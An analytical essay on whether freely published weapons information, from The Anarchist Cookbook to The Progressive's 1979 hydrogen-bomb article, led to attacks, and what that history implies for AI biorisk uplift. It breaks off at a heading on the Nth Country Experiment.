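# Published weapons information and the attacks that did or did not follow

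## The argument from freely available instructions

Instructions for making weapons have long been public. *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which includes recipes for explosives, went on sale in 1971. The American magazine *The Progressive* described the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and in 2012 two scientific journals printed papers on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus. Critics of each publication warned that readers might misuse it. Some attacks followed the *Cookbook* and none followed the magazine article or the H5N1 papers, so there were far fewer attacks than people had feared.

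Governments have now and then tried to stop such texts from circulating. In the late 1990s the US Congress made it illegal to share bomb instructions in certain narrow circumstances, though the law seems not to have been very effective, as Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* recalled in 2023. The article dealt with a newer source of instruction, the large language model (an AI system that answers questions in fluent text), and with the fear that it might help somebody make a biological weapon. People who find that fear exaggerated often appeal to the older history. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

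1. Instructions for making serious weapons have been public for years or decades.
2. Few attacks followed.
3. So something other than knowledge stops would-be attackers.
4. So a new source of knowledge, such as an AI system, adds little danger.

Several publications from the 2024 policy debate make all or much of this argument. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that AI does little to raise existing biosecurity risks because most of the useful information is already in textbooks, research papers and websites. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had concluded that language models offered nothing on bioweapons beyond what was already on the Internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites that finding and adds that information alone causes no harm until somebody has physically made and released something. A footnote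 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) mentions two studies that found no significant advantage for people using a language model over people using the Internet, and suggests that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks at all.

Those judgements concerned earlier models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' danger thresholds, reports that in May 2025 Anthropic provisionally began to treat one of its models as able to give significant help with such weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, and that OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5. What AI systems can teach is therefore changing quickly, but the inference from history does not depend on it. If lack of knowledge never held attackers back, even excellent instruction would change little.

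### Three barriers, and two kinds of knowledge

The argument depends heavily on what counts as knowledge, which a harmless example can clarify. Suppose someone wants to make a three-tier wedding cake as a surprise for a friend. The *knowledge barrier* is the difficulty of learning how to do it well enough to succeed, which here means learning to bake tiers that will bear each other's weight. The *materials barrier* is the difficulty of obtaining the substances, parts and equipment, here the outsize tins and an oven that will hold them. The *execution barrier* is the difficulty of building, testing, hiding and using the thing without failing or getting caught. The baker has to make the cake, hide it from the friend for two days and drive it across town in the July heat. The same three barriers apply to a weapon, which has to be hidden from the police.

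*Explicit knowledge* is what a writer can pass on in a text, such as the quantities and oven temperature in a recipe. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain by practice or from a teacher and that a text conveys poorly or not at all, such as an experienced baker's ability to feel when a batter has been mixed enough.

An attacker may also own instructions without needing them. A cookbook makes no difference to a professional who glances at it before making a cake she has made fifty times, but it does to a beginner who would otherwise have given up or made something much worse. *Counterfactual use* of a text is use without which the attack would not have happened or would have done less harm. *Uplift* is how much a source of help raises a person's chance of success, compared with what that person could use anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applies the same comparison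 to society as a whole under the name "marginal risk". In the paper's example, a language model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk.

The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge seems to weaken the argument that, because instructions were public, knowledge was not the obstacle. Public instructions lower the explicit part of the knowledge barrier but may leave the tacit part in place. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied this distinction to terrorists, using the Greek words *techne* for abstract technical knowledge and *mētis* for practical knowledge gained from experience. Kenney argued that militants can share much *techne* online but that the Internet is a poor way to pass on *mētis*, which is one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had not made more use of the Internet for training.

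Sceptics about AI risk can cite Kenney's finding because it implies that texts give attackers little help, but it can also be used against them. If manuals were of little use because readers never acquired the practical skill, then a lack of knowledge was stopping those readers, and a source that taught the practical part could make a difference where a manual had not.

Attacks may also be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit one. Motive determines how many people face the three barriers, but is not itself one of them.

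### When a barrier is binding

A barrier is *binding* if lowering it, with everything else unchanged, would lead to more attacks or worse ones. Knowledge can be binding even if materials or execution stop most people, depending on how the barriers combine. Two small models with invented numbers illustrate this.

In both models, 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Half of them know enough, a tenth can get the materials, and a twentieth can execute the plan.

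Call the first the *multiplying model*. Here the barriers are independent of each other: a person who knows how to build the weapon is neither more nor less likely than anyone else to have the materials, and so on. The expected number of attacks is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2.5.

If everybody had full knowledge, the 0.5 would become 1 and the expected number would double to 5. It would double however hard the other steps were. If execution were a hundred times harder, the expected number would be 0.025, and full knowledge would raise it to 0.05. Knowledge limits the expected number in every case, even though it is the easiest of the three barriers to pass.

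In the *scarcest-input model*, the scarcest requirement alone determines the number of attacks. If 500 people have the knowledge, 100 have the materials and 50 have the ability to execute, there are 50 attacks. Giving everyone the knowledge raises the 500 to 1,000, but the number of attacks stays at 50 because knowledge is not the scarcest requirement.

The same share of people has each input in both models, but the groups overlap differently. In the multiplying model, 5 of the 1,000 people have both the materials and the ability to execute, and on average half of those 5 lack only the knowledge, so a better text turns them into attackers. In the scarcest-input model, each smaller group is contained in the larger ones, so all 50 people who could carry out the plan already have the materials and the knowledge. A better text reaches 500 others, none of whom have the ability to execute the plan.

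So the fact that other barriers stop most attackers implies that more knowledge adds little danger only if something like the scarcest-input model is correct, meaning that people who could manage everything else nearly always know enough already. A low number of attacks does not establish this, because the scarcest-input model with two or three capable people instead of 50 yields the same handful of attacks as the multiplying model.

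The multiplying model still supports a more modest reassurance. If decades of open publication have taught most would-be attackers what they need, a new source can add little. In the example, full knowledge can only double the number of attacks because half the people already had it. If only one in a hundred had known enough, the number could have risen a hundredfold. But the existence of the texts doesn't prove that most would-be attackers have learned enough from them.

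### How the published models combine the barriers

Researchers who quantify these risks mostly multiply probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one, given success at all earlier stages, to get the probability that the attack succeeds. Help that raises the probability of passing one stage therefore raises the probability of the whole attack succeeding.

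This multiplication is exact, and it fits either toy model. In the scarcest-input example, half the people know enough, a fifth of those have the materials, and half of those with materials can execute, which again makes 50 out of 1,000. But raising one factor alone assumes that the others stay the same. If the other half learn enough but have no materials, the share of informed people with materials drops from a fifth to a tenth, and the product does not change. The paper partly guards against this by estimating each stage separately for actors of a given skill level, because a team that is good at one laboratory task is likely to be good at the next. One still has to find out whether the newly informed people resemble those who already knew.

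The same paper also argues that even a very large gain at the informational stages may add little to the overall probability while the physical stages remain very hard. But it notes that some stages can be passed in more than one way, and that treating them as a single hurdle understates the chance of success. Suppose that in the multiplying model there are two independent ways to get the materials, each open to a tenth of the people. The share who can get them by at least one way is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, and the expected number of attacks rises from 2.5 to 4.75. Someone who learns of a second way has gained only knowledge, but that knowledge lowers the materials barrier, so the barriers are not always as separate as the argument from history requires.

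*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains a full model of the multiplying kind, covering individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people at various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, would escape detection and would try in a given year, and then by the chance that the disease takes off. In one scenario, AI systems help with planning and enable a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, which raises the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. Part of that rise occurs because a larger share of people make the attempt, an effect that neither toy model includes.

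Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15 to 13 per cent, though the six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar medians. The result is not evidence that the barriers' effects multiply, because Righetti assumed that they do. The interviews behind the report address that question more directly. Many of the experts said that no single technical step currently blocks every attempt, and they described the defences as layers, each with holes. On this view, removing one layer can raise the risk, but by less if the remaining layers are strong.

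Even a firm sceptic such as the political scientist John Mueller may treat an attack as a chain of steps. He argued that a terrorist group seeking an atomic bomb faces a series of independent barriers, among them getting the nuclear material, finding skilled people and keeping the secret. *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller 2008) gives the early version of this argument. In the book that followed, *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he suggested that the odds of success were perhaps one in a million, or one in three billion, for each attempt. If such barriers multiply, a source of knowledge that doubled a group's chances would turn one in a million into one in 500,000. Mueller could reasonably dismiss that increase because the total would still be so small, but knowledge would still be limiting the group's chances. How small a probability has to be before one can ignore it depends on the harm. The central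 estimate in Righetti's scenario never gets much above 1 per cent a year, yet it still comes to about 12,000 additional expected deaths annually, because a single epidemic could kill millions.

Researchers dispute which step in a biological attack is hardest. Sandberg and Nelson, in their 2020 paper *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a chain of steps and found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers. The easier steps can still matter, as the multiplying model shows. Montague (2023) makes a much stronger claim, closer to the scarcest-input model, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He argues that finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread in the real world is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. In his view, progress in biotechnology or AI does not help,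 because the missing data must come from the outside world and only actors with large resources could collect it.

If Montague is right, someone without those resources gains nothing from better instructions on the earlier steps. But he offers this as theory and notes that empirical data are lacking. The theory also covers only new agents that could cause catastrophe on a very large scale, not pipe bombs or homemade poisons. The model that fits may well differ by weapon, so the precedents need separate treatment.

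### Questions for each case

The main evidence on which model is more accurate is a text's *attack record*, meaning the known attacks, failed attacks and foiled plots after it became available. The details of who did what are more informative than a count of incidents, which is of little use for this comparison.

If a manual was wrong or left out the difficult part, the lack of attacks does not show that a good manual would also have failed to help. It also matters who had the text. A manual that sold widely among the curious may have reached few people who wanted to kill, while one that circulated inside a militant group did reach such people.

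Police often find manuals in the homes of people they arrest, and prosecutors like to mention them, but possessing a manual is weak evidence that an attacker needed it. A former soldier with explosives training, for example, could have managed without the manual he owned. A case in which someone had the materials, time and nerve but was stuck until he found published instructions would count in favour of the multiplying model.

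Failed plots matter just as much, because they can show which barrier stopped the plotter. A plotter caught by police while buying the ingredients for a correct recipe ran into the materials or the execution barrier. One whose device did not go off because he misunderstood a step, or lacked the practice to carry it out, ran into the knowledge barrier even though he had the instructions. People who gave up because they could not follow a manual seldom appear in any file, so the attack record probably understates how often a lack of knowledge stopped people.

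## The Anarchist Cookbook and printed bomb manuals

William Powell was a teenager in New York, angry about the Vietnam War, when he began collecting instructions for bombs, drugs and booby traps. He first planned to print them on leaflets, but between 1968 and 1970 he turned them into a book. He did his research at the New York Public Library, where his sources included military texts, the Boy Scout handbook and the writings of other radicals. He sent the manuscript to more than 30 publishers before Lyle Stuart, who specialised in controversial titles, bought it and the copyright. *The Anarchist Cookbook* came out in January 1971.

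The Anarchist Cookbook sold well from the start. It cost $12 in hardcover and $5.95 in paperback, according to press cuttings in a file that the FBI (2011) released four decades later. Stuart told reporters that the first 6,500 copies had almost sold out. By 2016, sales had passed two million copies.

In 1970 members of the Weathermen, a militant left-wing group, blew themselves up while making bombs in a Greenwich Village house. Stuart said this would not have happened if they had known what was in the *Cookbook*. Peter Bergman, who wrote the preface, said that it contained hardly anything basic that a real radical did not already know. Both men had a book to sell, but they disagreed about whether the people most likely to attack could learn anything from it.

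Powell took Bergman's side. At a press conference in February 1971, he and Stuart said the book was for individuals who wanted to defend themselves against the government, not for extremist groups, which already had the information. Some radicals in the room set off stink bombs and called him a phony who was making money from the revolution.

Powell later turned against the *Cookbook* and its central idea, that violence is an acceptable way to bring about political change. He became an Anglican in 1976, left the United States in 1979 and spent much of his career teaching in international schools. He could not withdraw the book because Stuart owned the copyright. A new owner of the publishing house dropped the title in 1991, but an Arkansas firm bought the rights in 2002 and kept it in print. In 2013 Powell published an article asking that it go out of print quickly and quietly. He died in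 2016.

### How accurate the book was

In 1971 alarmed members of the public wrote to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, asking him to stop the sale of *The Anarchist Cookbook*. He replied that the bureau had no control over what the mass media published. The White House and a congressman asked the FBI for background on the book, and the bureau's laboratory went through it chapter by chapter.

The examiners called the book mostly accurate but often oversimplified, and said that Powell had largely compiled it from other sources. They found that the chapter on drugs mixed fact with fiction, and that the chapter on electronic surveillance described old techniques and exaggerated their results. They judged most of the information in the explosives chapter accurate and some of it wrong. They said that none of the explosives information was new, and that Powell had apparently taken it from books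 already on the market and from military publications that had been open to the public until recently.

The examiners would not call the explosives formulas incorrect, but they warned that some were incomplete and could endanger anyone who followed them. They thought the device diagrams could help a novice who already had a very basic background in explosives. CrimethInc., an anarchist collective that published a rival book, later called most of the recipes notoriously unreliable. It had a reason to disparage the *Cookbook*, but its complaint fits the laboratory's warning about missing steps.

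Because the *Cookbook* has those gaps, its readers' failures are poor evidence of what they would have done with a complete and correct text. The gaps also weaken Stuart's remark about the Weathermen, since a beginner who trusted the book might have had the same accident.

In July 1971 the Justice Department concluded that the book broke no federal law. Its lawyers found that Powell had not urged forcible resistance to the law or incited murder or arson, and they could not show that he intended readers to use the instructions in a riot.

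### The Justice Department's 1997 study

The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people, renewed debate over published bomb instructions. Within hours, someone posted directions for a similar bomb on the Internet, and another posting explained how to improve on the original. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed banning the spread of such information for criminal purposes. Congress dropped her proposal in 1996 and asked the Attorney General for a study instead.

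To carry it out, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) formed a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), a federal agency that investigates bombings. Some members looked for instructions in reference works and on the Internet. Criminal investigators went through their files on known bomb-makers and judged how much those people had probably used published information. Legal experts reviewed the existing law.

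Bomb-making instructions were easy to find. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to making bombs and similar weapons. Many came from underground presses. Others were handbooks for road builders and miners, and one was a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland. The FBI's explosives unit also had a collection of 48 underground publications, all easy to buy. A committee member found one website that listed more than 110 bomb-making texts, all of which visitors could open and print.

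The committee then listed crimes in which such texts had turned up. Apart from two ricin cases and a series of nuclear threats, nearly all of them involved bombs or other explosives. Three received the most attention:

- Walter Leroy Moody killed a federal judge, Robert Vance, and a lawyer, Robert Robinson, with bombs. Investigators who searched his house in Georgia found a copy of the *Cookbook*.
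- Ray and Cecilia Lampley and an associate, John Baird, began building a large bomb in Oklahoma in November 1995. They meant to attack either an Anti-Defamation League building or the Southern Poverty Law Center. They made the main explosive from one manual, and when Ray Lampley learned that it needed a separate detonator, he tried to make one from another. The FBI arrested all three before they could use it.
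- After the bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993, investigators found manuals in the possession of people connected with the attack. Those people had probably brought them from abroad, but the texts were copies of books written and printed in the United States.

The only count comes from ATF, which reported that between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that the suspects had obtained from the Internet. That is about three cases a year nationwide. The count leaves out printed books such as the *Cookbook* and uncaught bombers, so it understates how many bombers had instructions of some kind. Many of the bombings it includes may have happened even without the instructions.

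### Possession, use and counterfactual use

The department acknowledged that in some of its cases it had no hard evidence that the suspects had used the texts, but argued that possession was often strong circumstantial evidence of use. That inference may be fair when someone who owns a manual has just built a bomb, but it does not show that the person needed the manual to build it.

Many more bombers may own a manual than benefit from one. Suppose police search the homes of 100 bombers and find manuals in 60. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 owners consulted the manual while building the device, and that 10 of those 40 would otherwise have failed or built something weaker. A count of manuals would give 60 cases, but the manuals made a difference in only 10. The study reports how many bombers had manuals but does not estimate how often the manuals mattered.

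In the Moody case, the only evidence is possession. The department suggested that the World Trade Center bombers had consulted the manuals, since they had them, but it cited nothing they had built from a particular page.

The Lampley case provides much better evidence. The Lampleys worked from one text, then turned to a second for information they lacked. A group that already knew enough would probably not have needed the second text. They might still have continued without those two manuals, because dozens of others were on sale. FBI agents also found the *Cookbook* in their house, but the study does not connect it with any part of the bomb. If the Lampleys had owned only that book and said nothing about their methods, the case would have looked much like Moody's.

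The committee's list of court decisions is similarly mixed. One bomb-maker had read the *Cookbook*. Another bought books at gun shows to learn how to make bombs, which suggests that he did not already know. In other cases, investigators merely found books on explosives at a bomber's home. One murderer built his bomb from a Marine Corps training manual, and another bomber consulted the *Cookbook* and similar texts available in a police academy library.

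Home searches can also fail to show that someone used published information. The man who read in the police library did not need his own copy of what he read. In Topeka, Kansas, a suspect admitted that he had based his devices on a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for Judge Vance's killer, which described the killer's bombs in detail. An investigator looking for bomb manuals would probably have overlooked an old copy of the magazine.

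Because so many sources covered the same ground, most readers of Powell's book could have found another text if it had never existed, so the uplift from that one title was probably small. This shows only that one more manual of the same kind adds little. The uplift from all the texts together could be much larger, because without any of them a beginner would have had to find a teacher or experiment. To show that lack of knowledge was never the limiting factor, the argument from history has to compare having all these texts with having none.

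The known cases number a few dozen, against two million copies sold. Even if 1,000 buyers had built a bomb, that would be one for every 2,000 copies. This low rate mainly reflects a lack of motive, since most buyers never wanted to hurt anyone. To judge whether the instructions mattered, one would need to know how the few readers who did want to attack fared with the book and how they would have fared without it. The committee started from people already known to have made bombs and had no comparison group of people who wanted to make one but could not.

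### The rise in bombings

According to an FBI survey cited in the study, bombing incidents in the United States increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. Instructions also became easier to find during those years. But the U.S. Department of Justice noted that the survey had not tried to correlate the two, and that it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, was due to the spread of instructions. The FBI and ATF expected published instructions to keep playing a significant role in attacks, based on the cases they had seen.

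The timing also does not establish whether the texts caused the rise in bombings. The *Cookbook* had been on sale for 13 years by 1984, and most households had no Internet connection until after 1994. Better reporting or a fashion for small homemade explosives among teenagers could also explain the rise. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether bombings rose fastest among people who had the texts, or whether the devices increasingly resembled the published designs.

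Feinstein was much more confident. In a June 1997 speech, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), she said that authorities attributed the growing number of explosive devices to the Internet. She reported that 178 devices had been found in Los Angeles County in the first half of 1996, compared with 86 in all of 1995, but she did not say how many of the makers had used online instructions. She also named two manuals that investigators had found among the possessions of Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, and concluded that terrorists were using material from the Internet. However, at least one of the two was a printed book, which her staff had tried to borrow from the Library of Congress.

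Her figures on children are more informative. ATF reported that 15 juveniles died and 366 were injured while making explosive devices between 1992 and 1995. Feinstein attributed most of these casualties to the Internet, again without a breakdown. The Justice Department described an accident in August 1996 in which two boys aged 11 and 14, in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, followed instructions from the Internet and were badly burned when the mixture caught fire on a kitchen stove. The same month, a member of an online discussion group complained that a posted recipe had nearly blown his arms off.

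The instructions plainly contributed to these accidents, because the boys were unlikely to have thought of the mixture by themselves. They had the ingredients and were willing to try, but they lacked the judgement that comes with practice, and they got hurt. Such cases suggest that a public recipe does have an effect but doesn't remove the knowledge barrier, though the harm here fell on the readers.

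### 18 U.S.C. 842(p)

The study recommended a narrow new law, and Congress passed one in 1999 after Feinstein's proposal had failed several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so, if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 for an individual.

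Under these terms, a bookseller who sells the *Cookbook* to a stranger commits no offence, and neither does a publisher who suspects that some unknown reader will misuse it. Congress kept the law narrow because the First Amendment protects most publication of truthful information, even dangerous information. The department had warned that knowledge of another person's plans is hard to prove, since courts usually require the defendant to have been practically certain of the result. It cited an older law against teaching people to make or use weapons for a civil disorder, which had led to only two reported court decisions by 1997.

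The manuals stayed on sale and online after the new law, so a fall in bombings after 1999 would not have shown that removing instructions prevents attacks. Semafor judged that the law was not very effective, which fits its limited reach.

### Crimes that police and courts have tied to the book

Anyone counting the *Cookbook*'s appearances in criminal cases must first establish which text the police found. *Books as Contraband* (Breinholt, 2018), a law lecturer's survey of American court cases, shows that officers came to use "anarchist cookbook" as a generic name for criminal instructions. In 2010 a policeman used it for a different book, which he found in a house with what appeared to be homemade bombs. Online texts also circulated under the name. In December 1998 a computer user complained to the FBI about an unsolicited email offering "version VI" for $14.99. That version had more than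 200 entries, including some on credit card fraud and computer hacking. Someone who followed one of these online texts may have used nothing that Powell wrote.

The clearest case in Breinholt's survey is that of Robert John Collins, who was convicted in Nevada over a destructive device mailed to a state trooper's home. Police found the *Cookbook* in Collins's house, and an accomplice testified that the two men had followed its instructions to build three earlier devices. This is strong evidence that they used the book, and it plausibly made a difference to the attack. Building the earlier devices also gave them practice before they posted the fourth. Kenney's point that texts convey practical skill poorly still holds, but a text can tell people what to practise, and they can then acquire some of the skill themselves.

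John W. Rogers, convicted in Chicago of possessing an unregistered firearm, said that he had relied on the *Cookbook* when he altered the weapon. His own statement makes the link strong, although it concerns a gun rather than a bomb. In another case, prosecutors sought a heavier sentence for a state trooper who had put a bomb in his wife's car, arguing that he had gained special skill in demolition by reading the book. But they had a reason to make that claim, and reading about demolition does not by itself amount to skill.

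Reports also connect the book's instructions with the Croatian nationalists who hijacked a TWA airliner and left a bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York in 1976. Thomas Spinks, who took part in bombing ten American abortion clinics, is also said to have consulted the book during the campaign. These claims of use are stronger evidence than possession of a copy, but they do not specify what the bombers took from the book or what they already knew, so the links are moderate at best.

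In other cases the link is weak. After the bombing of two military recruiting offices in Portland, Oregon, in 1973, a witness described the *Cookbook* as part of the group's library. The court convicted Frank Giese, a professor who owned a radical bookshop, although prosecutors could not connect him with the books in evidence. Randy Ellis, also in Oregon, owned a copy when police charged him with receiving stolen explosives. An appeals court overturned his conviction because the book had no bearing on whether he knowingly had the explosives. Reports linked the London transport bombers of 2005 to the book without establishing that they built anything from it. The man who shot 12 people dead in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012 also had a copy.

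Court records seldom show whether an attacker could have succeeded without a manual, because judges and juries do not need to decide that. In the Rogers appeal, the judges accepted the written instructions as evidence because they made it more likely that Rogers was the person who had committed the crime. A manual can help identify the culprit in this way even if he could have committed the crime without it.

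British prosecutions provide even less evidence about devices, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, whether or not anybody built a bomb. In 2017 a jury acquitted Joshua Walker, who was charged only with possessing the *Cookbook*. In 2021 courts convicted two other men of possessing it. Oliver Bel was a Cambridge mathematics graduate who had written of wanting to go on a killing spree, and Ben John was a student who had a copy on his computer.

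## The Progressive's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb

A reader of the *Cookbook* could buy most of what its recipes called for, but nobody can buy most of what is needed for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. Even so, in 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from explaining how the weapon works. The magazine had a circulation of about 40,000. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had an economics degree and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses.

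### How Morland worked out the principle

Morland was a former air force captain who wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons. He gave lectures to environmental activists and thought that a model warhead he could open in front of them would make the bomb seem real. To build the model, he had to find out what was inside a warhead.

In a talk to a law school symposium, Morland (2005) described his search for the secret of the hydrogen bomb. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew it, and a student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town with a bomb-component factory, gave him a partial answer. He looked up the hydrogen bomb in two encyclopedias, but their drawings did not match. He interviewed five eminent people, none of whom both knew the secret and wanted to help. *The Progressive* then commissioned an article and gave him $500 for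 travel, and he toured six of the seven factories that made the components. He said he learned everything about the factories except what they made. That November a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project made a passing remark about one of the encyclopedia drawings, and Morland saw how the two drawings might fit together.

All these sources were open to anyone, but combining them took him most of a year. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded. The article would therefore have saved a reader some effort, though how much depended on the reader.

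Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago reviewed a draft for the magazine in February 1979. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recalled finding serious errors in it, along with some plausible ideas that were new to them. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. The draft gave no sizes, proportions or precise shapes, and they judged that a country starting from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

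George Stanford, one of the four, had another worry, that the article would take away some of the bomb's mystique and so prompt a government to begin research it would otherwise have left alone. Sam Day, the managing editor, answered that mystique did not deter governments that had the industry and the desire to build the weapon.

Rathjens also urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he gave a draft to the Department of Energy. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that the article contained secret data, and the government sued on 8 March.

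### Judge Warren's injunction

The Secretary of State told the court that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread and would irreparably damage national security. The Secretary of Defense predicted that it would substantially increase the risk of proliferation. Government lawyers admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that nobody had yet published certain concepts together.

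Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) worried that the article could help a "medium size nation" build a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering it past blind alleys. As an example, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left a seemingly elementary idea out of their work on chain reactions, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the weapon requires a large and sophisticated industry as well as resourceful scientists.

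Warren also doubted that the information was as easy to find as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one. He took the weapon's rarity as a sign that knowledge was scarce, which is the opposite of how today's sceptics reason. But a shortage of materials, money or interest would also make the weapon rare.

Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, which could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. This argument can justify an injunction even when the feared outcome is unlikely, so Warren did not need to make a confident forecast, but he made one in his formal findings. He had written in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster towards a hydrogen bomb, but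 in the findings he stated that publication *would* cause immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' programmes.

### Why the government dropped the case

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. The government had declassified it by mistake. The government's lawyers argued that a reader would need Morland's article to understand the report, and the injunction stayed in force.

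Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, did more damage to the government's case. As a hobby, he had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first design that the Department of Energy classified would win. In August he wrote to a senator, describing what he had worked out without seeing Morland's article. The department classified the letter too, but a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government then declared that the secret was out and dropped its case.

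*The Progressive* printed the article unaltered in its November 1979 issue. A month later it ran a full page of corrections, many of which Morland had gathered from court papers and from documents that surfaced during the dispute. He concluded that some of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong.

The lawsuit may have revealed more than the article did. DeVolpi and his Argonne colleagues thought Morland's guesses were nearly worthless to another country without official confirmation, but government witnesses had stated in public affidavits that his description was essentially correct. The physicists complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, which the Department of Energy then classified.

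### Hydrogen bombs since 1979

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs before the article appeared. Two more countries have since claimed to have done so:

- India announced that one of the devices it exploded in May 1998 was a hydrogen bomb. Many foreign experts doubted that it had worked as designed, and in 2009 a senior Indian scientist who had taken part in the tests said it had not.
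- North Korea claimed a hydrogen bomb test in January 2016, which most outside analysts disbelieved, and another in September 2017. The second explosion was large enough to make the claim plausible.

Pakistan has tested atomic bombs but has not claimed a hydrogen bomb test, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons at all.

There is no public evidence that India, North Korea or any other country used Morland's article. Weapons programmes do not disclose what their designers read, so somebody may still have found it useful. But by 1998 an Indian designer could have used other published explanations, including an illustrated one in *U.S. News & World Report* in 1995.

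The timing also shows no sign of an effect. China went from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb in less than three years, between 1964 and 1967, without the article. North Korea took about 11 years, from 2006 to 2017, and India claimed a hydrogen bomb 24 years after its first nuclear test. The comparison is rough, because India chose not to test anything between 1974 and 1998. Still, if a missing idea had been the main obstacle, countries would probably have moved faster once it was in print. Nothing that followed supports Warren's firm prediction of immediate damage, though his weaker statement that the article could possibly help someone is nearly impossible to refute.

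*Twenty Years After* (Secrecy & Government Bulletin, 1999) describes a similar concern raised that year. Sam Cohen, a retired weapons designer, complained that a congressional report had printed a warhead drawing that India or Pakistan could use as a blueprint. The drawing came from the 1995 magazine article. To a layperson, it showed little more than Morland had published in 1979, and it repeated at least one of his mistakes. Allen Thomson, a former CIA scientist, pointed out that it omitted crucial features.

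### A principle and a working weapon

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, had supported the government with an affidavit that impressed Warren. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, thought Bethe had signed it without seeing all the evidence. They argued the matter in private letters that remained unknown to outsiders until 1999. Morland (2002) published the full set in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*.

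Bethe was afraid that the article would help a second tier of industrial countries, above all South Africa and Argentina and to a lesser degree India and Brazil. He thought their scientists might not be quite good enough to discover the main idea themselves but would learn it from the article. As evidence that the idea was hard to discover, he cited the ten years France had needed to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb (the actual gap was eight). He was not worried about West Germany or Japan, which could probably discover the principle themselves but had decided against nuclear weapons.

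Kidder replied that a hydrogen bomb is of no concern until a country can build an atomic bomb. Any country that can do so, he argued, has capable physicists who would search the open literature, find the relevant reports published since 1976 and draw the right conclusion. This is the scarcest-input model, in which anyone who could manage everything else already knows enough. Kidder thought the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was the supply of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that every atomic bomb needs. A hydrogen bomb would then require an unpredictable number of test explosions, at least one of them very large, and these could provoke sanctions or even a military attack.

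Bethe agreed that all this was difficult but believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line for as long as possible. His view is closer to the multiplying model, where every obstacle reduces the total. Like Stanford, he worried that a government that had renounced nuclear weapons might reconsider if a hydrogen bomb began to seem feasible. In his last note he accepted Kidder's point about two of the published sources, but not about France.

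The later history of Bethe's four countries fits Kidder's view better. South Africa built a few atomic bombs and then dismantled them, and Argentina and Brazil built none. Only India claimed a hydrogen bomb, and Bethe had ranked it among the lesser worries. Their governments' decisions about whether to have nuclear weapons seem to have mattered far more than access to one idea.

### The Nth Country Experiment

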